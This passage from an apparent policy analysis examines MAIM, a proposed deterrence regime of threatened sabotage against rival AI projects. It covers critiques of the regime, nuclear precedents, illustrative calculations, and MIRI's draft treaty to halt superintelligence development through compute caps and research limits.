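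**Communicated escalation ladders** would keep one side from mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war. Each government would explain which projects alarm it and how it might respond, so that its rival would understand what a cyberattack on a data centre meant. Leaving this unclear is dangerous because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the US nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A ladder also gives the state building the AI several chances to stop before its rival escalates further. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to improve their cyberweapons, because a state that can disable a project by hacking has less need for missiles.

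**Building data centres away from cities** would limit the number of people harmed if deterrence failed. Nuclear planners had a similar idea, called city avoidance, which meant aiming at military targets and keeping missile silos away from large populations. Hendrycks notes that an attacker could disable the power plant that feeds a data centre, which would be far more provocative if the plant also served a city. Remote sites would not protect everyone, since hospitals and businesses far away may depend on their computers.

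Transparency into data centres would help rivals tell a dangerous project from one that only runs chatbots. Without it, a nervous government might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military activity. But members can withdraw from such arrangements, as the United States did from Open Skies in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

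Aircraft cannot detect what software a data centre is running, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect it, an idea they call speculative. An AI inspector would examine code on site and report only whether the operator was complying, without revealing trade secrets or classified material. They also mention joint off-switches, which would allow states to stop a project without attacking it.

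In 1946, the Soviet Union had reason to resist inspection because inspectors might show American bombers where to strike. Under MAIM, by contrast, each side deliberately accepts that its rivals know where its data centres are and could disable them. A government that agreed to this would still want to keep inspectors away from its other military secrets.

### Nonproliferation to terrorists and rogue states

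Deterrence works only on actors that have something they fear losing. A terrorist group has no large data centres to threaten, and it may welcome a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want great powers to keep dangerous AI away from such groups and from reckless states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and companies would protect their model weights and build safeguards into the models they offer the public.

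The chip controls complement deterrence. They limit the number of states that could attempt a recursion, and records of where chips are would make a project harder to hide. The United States and China could both support them, since neither gains if terrorists obtain a powerful AI system.

Companies need to protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists from stealing them, but Hendrycks and colleagues oppose trying to make AI projects secure against superpowers. They expect that this would take years and make American companies less competitive, for example by excluding many foreign researchers. Rivals would also be unable to see what was happening and could assume the worst. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes.

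The intermediate level of security may be difficult to maintain. A weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence could also let in a capable criminal group. A spy who can inspect a model may be able to copy it, which would spread the capability that nonproliferation was supposed to contain. Theft might ease the rivalry between two superpowers by narrowing the gap between them, but it would also create another copy to steal.

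### Competing without a bid for superintelligence

Competitiveness, the last part of the strategy, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Hendrycks does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily. He wants states to compete over chips, robots and drones rather than race to superintelligence. A country that feels secure in these areas has less reason to take risks to gain dominance.

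Chip supply is the most urgent concern. Hendrycks points out that Western-aligned countries contribute more than 90% of the value in the AI chip supply chain, but the last stage is in Taiwan. He cites forecasts that put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more. More chip factories in the United States would make the US chip supply less vulnerable to such an invasion.

Competitiveness can also weaken deterrence. Better models and more chips bring a recursion closer, so rivals would have less time to respond to one. If a country's armed forces and economy rely on the same data centres as its AI research, an attack on the research could look like an attack on the whole country. New domestic chip factories would also remove a weak point that rivals could use to slow a dangerous project.

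A large American lead would also make the vulnerability less mutual, because a state with no frontier AI project has nothing for others to sabotage in return. Delaney suggests that Russia may therefore have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. To deter such a state, the United States would have to threaten something other than that state's AI.

### From threats to verification

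Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for "some years" while states build a more stable system. They do not expect MAIM to last for decades. In its simplest form it needs no treaty, since governments can rely on their own spies and hackers. The fear of sabotage is then supposed to make governments want inspections.

Suppose Washington would sabotage any Chinese data centre that it thought had more than a 20% chance of housing a recursion. If Washington put the chance at 30% for a centre that in fact only ran consumer services, Beijing could protect the centre by letting inspectors in. Washington would benefit too, by avoiding a needless and dangerous attack. MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular, since states need good information to make the threat credible in the first place.

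With inspections in place, states could agree on earlier and more precise limits than a ban on fully autonomous research. Each state could still sabotage a project that broke the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals would reject a halt to development unless they could detect violations and stop them. The Baruch Plan failed because each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. MAIM avoids part of this problem because both sides are already vulnerable before they start to negotiate.

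Hendrycks and colleagues allow that states might eventually attempt a recursion together. They would want it closely supervised, prepared over a long period and free from the pressure of a race, and Hendrycks adds that other countries would need a clear share of the benefits. Such a project would resemble the plans for joint international control of AI, but states would reach it by first making sure that none of them could succeed alone.

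## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to give states a few years to set up inspections. Until then, governments would have to judge when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to sabotage, and the rival would have to back down rather than fight. Most critics accept that states can disrupt each other's AI projects, but doubt that threats to do so would stop a determined government, or that a government could carry them out without starting a war.

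### When an attack seems worthwhile

A government that is considering sabotage has something to gain if

*chance that the project would be catastrophic for it × chance that sabotage works × size of the loss*

exceeds the expected cost of escalation. As an illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.3, the chance that sabotage works is 0.5 and the loss is 100. The attack is then worth 15, and if escalation has an expected cost of 10, attacking pays. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, the attack is worth only 5 and it should hold back. The tipping point is 0.2.

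The two cases differ only in the attacker's opinion of the rival's project. Nobody can check that opinion, because no one has built superintelligence and there is no record of past forecasts to learn from. Two competent analysts could look at the same satellite pictures and estimate 10% and 30%.

The tipping point also depends on the kind of attack. These figures are again illustrative, with a loss of 100 throughout:

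| Attack | Chance it works | Expected cost of escalation | Attack pays if the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| Starting case | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 60 | 75% |

A cheap, deniable attack can be worthwhile on weak suspicion, while a missile strike requires near certainty. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that strong defences discourage an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking, and that some ways of attacking AI put very little at risk. If this is right, MAIM would most likely lead to frequent minor sabotage, which might not stop a government determined to go on.

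### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough, such as a new model architecture, and respond too late. They could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a bid for superintelligence.

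Arnold thinks that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, compute and data centres, when better algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. This shows that a rival's progress can go unnoticed. It is weaker evidence that spies would miss an intelligence recursion, because running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at once would require an enormous number of chips.

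False alarms may be the harder problem. Suppose that one in twenty large data centres houses a dangerous project, and that an intelligence agency flags 80% of the dangerous sites but also 10% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 data centres, it would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged site would have a 30% chance of being dangerous. In the starting case above, that is enough to justify an attack, even though seven out of ten attacks would hit a harmless site. If only one data centre in fifty were dangerous, a flagged site would have a 14% chance of being dangerous, and an attack would not be justified. The agency would have no reliable way to tell which of these two rates was the true one.

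METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely even though the company gave METR's staff access to its internal data. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement with much worse access, about a company that may be trying to mislead it. Arnold points out that a state has good reason to understate its progress if it expects sabotage.

Rivals may also have too little time to respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a recursion could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years, and think states could agree on earlier limits if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence. The gradual acceleration at Anthropic fits the slower projections better so far, but it does not show how fast AI would improve once people were no longer involved.

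Delaney adds that noticing a project is easier than predicting its effects. He thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might know exactly what an American company was doing and still not see it as a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM does not create this problem, since governments would spy on each other and fear surprises anyway. But this does not show that MAIM would work. MAIM relies on governments acting on what they see, so it needs better information than a deterrence system in which they wait. Governments will lack that information until they have something better than espionage.

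### A line that nobody can see

Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards a forbidden goal in steps too small to provoke a response. An American company might gradually add chips and let AI take over one research task after another. China would object to the final result, but it might never find a single step that justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a full intelligence recursion would clearly cross a line, and they argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of a Russian jet near NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what the jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it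 knew that NATO would not respond.

Vagueness can even make a threat more effective. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to an explicit limit, but may stay further back if the threat is less precise. Critics who say that MAIM cannot work without an exact red line are therefore setting too strict a requirement.

The comparison with the power grid is still weak evidence, because rivals may have had little reason to attack it in peacetime, whereas an AI company gains something from every step towards the limit. The company may also believe it has not crossed the limit, since "fully autonomous" research is partly a matter of definition. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether research was fully autonomous if people still contributed to 20%, 5% or 1% of the code changes.

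If words fail to show where the line is, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the first acts of sabotage to do so. This conflicts with their claim that anonymous sabotage can also deter. For sabotage to communicate a limit, the victim has to recognise it, know who did it and work out what prompted it. A company whose training run performs badly for no clear reason learns very little, and its engineers may blame a bug. Hiding sabotage makes it safer, but it is hard to see how hidden sabotage could also serve as a warning.

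### Would sabotage stop the project or only delay it?

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a government. It loses its project whether it gives it up out of fear or goes ahead and is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by trying except money. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis likewise thought that sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to deter it.

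Sabotage might not end the builder's project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND group's judgement that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

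An attacker may have to disable only the few largest data centres if a recursion needs one of them, but the attack would have to be much broader if many smaller centres can do the same work together. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Delaney describes two other ways to cause a long delay. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have, which might make the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes. The more extreme one is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. It would also damage hospitals, the power grid and the armed forces, so it could hardly count as limited sabotage.

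Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows it down. It may also choose safer research methods if rivals threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous ones. If it keeps going despite warnings and mild attacks, its rivals at least learn what it intends.

Adding sabotage to the basic game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) supports part of this reply. In that game, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them ends up building AGI. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, that coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, and that the expense and added risk of accelerating amount to a loss of 15. Accelerating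 brings an expected gain of 24, which outweighs the loss. If sabotage holds the chance of being first down to 60%, the gain falls to 8, and the country does better to continue its project at the normal pace.

The value of a delay also depends on who carries out the attack. If the gap is seven months, a six-month delay would let China nearly catch up with the United States. The same delay would help Russia much less because it has no comparable project. If a delay avoids only a quarter of the loss, the attack in the starting case is worth less than 4, well below its cost of 10. A country in Russia's position would need to attack repeatedly or do much more damage each time. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

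### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and some have done it. Their experience is the closest available evidence on preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor before it began operating | Iraq started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
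| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that was nearly finished | Syria neither rebuilt it nor retaliated |
| Iran, around 2010 | The Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites, and Israel killed leading scientists | The Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years, and inspectors could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium |

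The attack on Syria was the clearest success. The programme depended on a single reactor, and Syria had relied on help from North Korea to build it. Israel also kept quiet about the raid for years, so Syria's government could avoid public humiliation by pretending that little had happened. This supports the idea that deniable attacks are less likely to escalate.

The 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor appeared to succeed, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a programme that outsiders could not see. Historians disagree about how much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making one in secret. An AI developer might respond to sabotage in a similar way, by moving its work to hidden or scattered sites. Rivals would then find the next stage harder to observe and sabotage, and MAIM depends on their ability to do both.

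AI projects are easier to restart than nuclear ones in some respects. A company can build a new data centre within months and keep copies of its model weights in many places. Bombing a building would not destroy the weights or the engineers' knowledge. Replacing a large number of advanced chips could take longer, especially for China. But a delay of months also matters more in AI, because the follower is only months behind. A two-year delay disappointed those who wanted to end Iran's nuclear programme, but in an AI race it could let the follower overtake the leader.

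None of these targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. Both governments decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran, but under MAIM the United States and China would each be threatening a country that could destroy its cities.

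The record may also omit cases in which a government secretly abandoned a weapons programme because it feared an attack, since historians may never learn of them. The table contains only cases in which the threat of attack failed to prevent the programme, so it can show what attacks achieve but not how often threats work.

### Threatening a nuclear power over computer research

Governments regard training an AI model as normal business activity and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM could work only if these attitudes changed a great deal. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless.

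China might also decide that nuclear war was worse than American domination. Washington could encourage that conclusion by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, a policy Wildeford and Delaney describe as an alternative to accepting MAIM. Or American officials might not believe Chinese threats. Delaney notes that China has a long history of issuing "final warnings" that led to nothing.

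Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, yet it became the basis of nuclear strategy. They also reject the RAND group's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and its rivals are defending themselves.

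International law gives this argument limited support. Mueller explains that a pre-emptive war, which a state starts because its enemy is about to attack, may be legal, while a preventive war usually is not. The saboteurs would have to persuade other countries that building superintelligence itself amounted to an imminent attack, before anyone had seen what it could do.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent for taking such risks, since the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think states might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

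The objection is therefore much stronger against missile strikes than against hacking. States already spy on and hack each other, so a threat of more hacking is easy to believe. But a government that expected nothing worse could strengthen its cybersecurity, accept some delays and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder works only if the builder also believes the threats on the higher rungs. Changing attitudes might make those threats more credible, but attitudes would have to change before the first intelligence recursion began.

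The leader also has a credibility problem. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might accept damage to its own AI projects if it could damage a rival's better one. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something more valuable than China's data centres, and China might doubt that it would carry out that threat over a covert cyberattack. The United States might also be unable to prove who was responsible.

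### When time seems to be running out

A government that fears a rival's project could wait for better information and attack later if the danger proved real. In the starting case, attacking now is worth 15 minus the cost of 10, a net gain of 5. Suppose instead that the government waits a month and learns for certain whether the project is dangerous. There is a 30% chance that it is, and if sabotage is still 50% likely to work, attacking then is worth 50 minus the cost of 10, a net gain of 40. The expected net gain from waiting is 0.3 × 40, or 12, so waiting is better than attacking now.

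Now suppose the project is moving so fast that sabotage will have only a 20% chance of working a month later. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 10, or 3, and attacking at once is better. The government would attack because it believes its chance to act is disappearing, even though it is no more suspicious of the project than before.

Arnold worries that both sides could reason this way. In his AI Frontiers article, he describes a government whose rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence. The government expects the rival to attack, so it attacks first. The rival can predict this and has a reason to attack even earlier. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also pointed out that the threat of sabotage might encourage a state to finish its project before anyone could attack, since a superintelligence might then protect it.

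Several RAND researchers have studied the question more systematically. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. Mueller draws on their work to note that the first state to build AGI might also attack, to keep its lead. Discussions of MAIM usually assume that the follower would attack.

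The newsletter Import AI sums up one answer to whether AI makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. This puts anyone who advises governments in a dilemma, because officials who take superintelligence seriously may become more willing to attack, while those who never do will not prepare for losing control of it. MAIM depends on officials taking superintelligence seriously, because a government that is unconcerned about a rival's AI will not threaten to sabotage it.

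Some evidence about how officials might react comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advised the US government during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting head start recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. Real officials may be more cautious, because they would have to live with the consequences. But bypassing normal procedures would remove one of the main safeguards against acting on a false alarm.

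*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round.

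Root's first game supports the prediction in MAIM that rivals will sabotage each other's projects, but not the hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough to prevent dangerous projects. If deterrence worked, those projects would never start and nobody would have to attack them. In Root's game, both countries keep attacking and both end up poorer. This outcome follows from the payoffs Root assumed, so it cannot show what real governments would do. In the last version of the game, shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control build up over time, which can give the two countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

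Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure to attack comes from the prospect of superintelligence, and that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. This is reasonable if the race is slow, but in a fast race the government might not have time to escalate step by step, and the last chance to stop the project could come before the first warning had any effect.

There is some reassurance in the historical record. Mueller points out that wars between states are rare, that governments seldom start them by accident, and that leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large. A Chinese government might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the result and put it to better use. But Mueller also mentions Japan, whose leaders chose war in 1941 because they thought their position could only get worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel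 the same.

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, the delay MAIM is meant to bring would prolong the most dangerous period, unless MAIM also made projects much more transparent. Brundage's argument gives more reason to want the delay.

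### Protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. It could scatter data centres, build in spare capacity and prepare essential services to operate during an attack. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, partly so that American AI progress can continue.

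Mazarr argues that this is closer to nuclear deterrence, which relied on making a first strike futile. MAIM would instead make a first strike on AI projects easier and rely on both sides to threaten one.

The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects progress to consist of many small steps that affect some fields years before others, so that no country gains complete power all at once. Governments would then have time to adapt and would risk little by promising not to attack. If AI research sped up suddenly, that promise would help the leader finish its project while its rivals could do nothing, and the rivals would have to trust a promise that the leader might no longer need to keep. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would make panic more likely.

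The two approaches also conflict in practice because, as Mueller notes, a country cannot make its AI projects as secure as possible against attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. American companies own most of the data centres and may refuse to do either if it costs them money. Mueller does think it would be useful in any case to get better at identifying who is behind a covert attack. That would make it harder to sabotage a rival and escape blame, and would reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong country.

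Delaney compares outcomes rather than strategies. MAIM might lead to a nuclear war, or to a joint slowdown that gives researchers more time to make AI safe. If China never attacks, the United States might build superintelligence alone, with less time for safety. The choice between these risks depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would improve the chance of keeping control, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to let the United States shape it alone. Someone who thinks control is almost impossible without a long pause may accept even some missile strikes, while someone who expects a nuclear war to ruin civilisation would do almost anything to avoid them. Delaney concludes that both should support research into verification, because verification would let states enforce a slowdown without sabotage.

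## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Slowing AI development without sabotage would require rules that rivals accept in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed set, a draft of fifteen articles that MIRI published in November 2025. A conference version appeared in July 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's current text leaves most of the compliance checking to the American and Chinese governments, since each would want to rely on its own evidence, whereas an earlier MIRI text relied on a strong central authority.

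### Why halt instead of racing or threatening

Scher and colleagues note that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they argue that governments accept nothing close to this risk from other technologies. They also think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue goals that people would endorse. If they are right, the country that won the race to build superintelligence would be the first to lose control of it.

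A pause by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want a worldwide halt.

MAIM would allow AI development to continue until a project threatened to bring dominance or loss of control. Scher and colleagues want to stop development much earlier, because developers cannot predict a model's capabilities before training it. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a deleted model may survive in hidden copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Governments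 can therefore prevent training by watching only large data centres, but if they wait until a model has been trained, they may have to watch almost every small cluster.

### What the draft requires

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Each member could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would manage the agreement from day to day. In an emergency, this body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

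Every party would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft limits compute instead. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as their best guesses:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
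| Training a new model | Under 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Over 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. The chip limit also supports the training limits. Under optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

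The cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 existing models had already used more than the cap allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. The others set the limit 10 to 1,000 times higher than this treaty does.

Parties would have 120 days to gather their chip clusters into registered sites. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work, and would have them switched off if they could not verify this. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The technical body could make exceptions to the cap for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

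States that stayed outside the treaty would struggle to get AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions" such as cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The attacker would have to announce its target and stop once the danger was over. The same rules would apply to parties that cheated. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

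Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe one possible path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year and announce large training runs in advance.
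3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the halt to work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They develop superintelligence once they know how to do so safely.

A weakness of this path is that companies could keep training larger models during the first three stages. The longer those stages took, the more capable existing models would be when the halt began.

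### The costs of a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose some benefits of more capable AI, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. People could still use existing models, which limits the loss, but investors have paid for data centres expecting better models.

The United States would give up its technological lead but keep some advantage, because it could still run permitted models on more chips than any rival. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of the largest known data centre, in Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But under the cap, neither country could use its extra chips to train a better general-purpose model.

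Inspections could also leak secrets. Before any training run above 10²² operations, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data. Inspectors could not take data away, and military sites could rely more on automated checks, but American companies would still have Chinese inspectors in their buildings.

The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, since it would concentrate AI chips in fewer places and require states to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to bring decisive power. Otherwise, the agreement would give governments new powers over research to prevent a danger that was still remote. The halt would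 also leave existing AI available for surveillance, so it would do little to address Amodei's worry that dictators will use AI against their own people.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective at the rate that developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

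If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years a run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations is as good as a run of 10²⁴ × *rᵗ* operations with the original methods. For comparison, the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Capped run after 3 years is worth | Capped run after 5 years is worth | Time to match the largest runs of 2025 |
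|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9 years |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 2.7 years |
| 50× | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³² | 1.6 years |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, a legal training run could therefore produce, within three years, a model better than any from 2025. After five years, a legal run would be equivalent to one using 200 times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025.

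Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would soon have to monitor very small groups of chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, holding capability constant would require a cap of 10²¹ operations after three years. Sixteen unregistered H100s could perform that many in about 17 hours. After five years the cap would have to be 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could reach in under three hours. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold each year, the cap required after three years would be low enough for sixteen H100s to exceed it in less than a month.

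The estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about twentyfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have few models to compare and don't know how much compute developers used.

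Progress might also slow under a cap. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, some of it written by larger models. Under the agreement, nobody could train a larger model to write such data, although existing models would remain available. Other gains seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In small experiments it needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, and in runs thirty times larger it needed 26 times less. If this pattern holds, capping training runs would also stop part of the efficiency gain.

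That evidence is weak for training runs near the cap, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. So the tenfold rate is a reasonable warning of what could happen if research continued freely, but a poor forecast of progress under the agreement.

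### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as compute. Parties would prohibit or closely supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small clusters, and better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Supervised training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so a new method would be a sign that someone had broken the rules. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

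Without such limits, a cap might fail suddenly. The transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary efficiency gains. A similar discovery during the halt could make the cap far too high before the technical body had time to lower it. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The number of people to monitor may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on an unconventional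 method without anyone noticing.

Research bans also create legal and scientific problems. American law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violated free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field. It could also slow safety research, because understanding better how models learn can help researchers make them both safer and more capable.

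The ban also assumes that humans do the research. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI now speeds up this research considerably. Barnett classes a system as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. If today's best models meet that description, an agreement signed now would have to control how people use existing models, which would be much harder for inspectors to check than large training runs.

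### Chips that pile up during a halt

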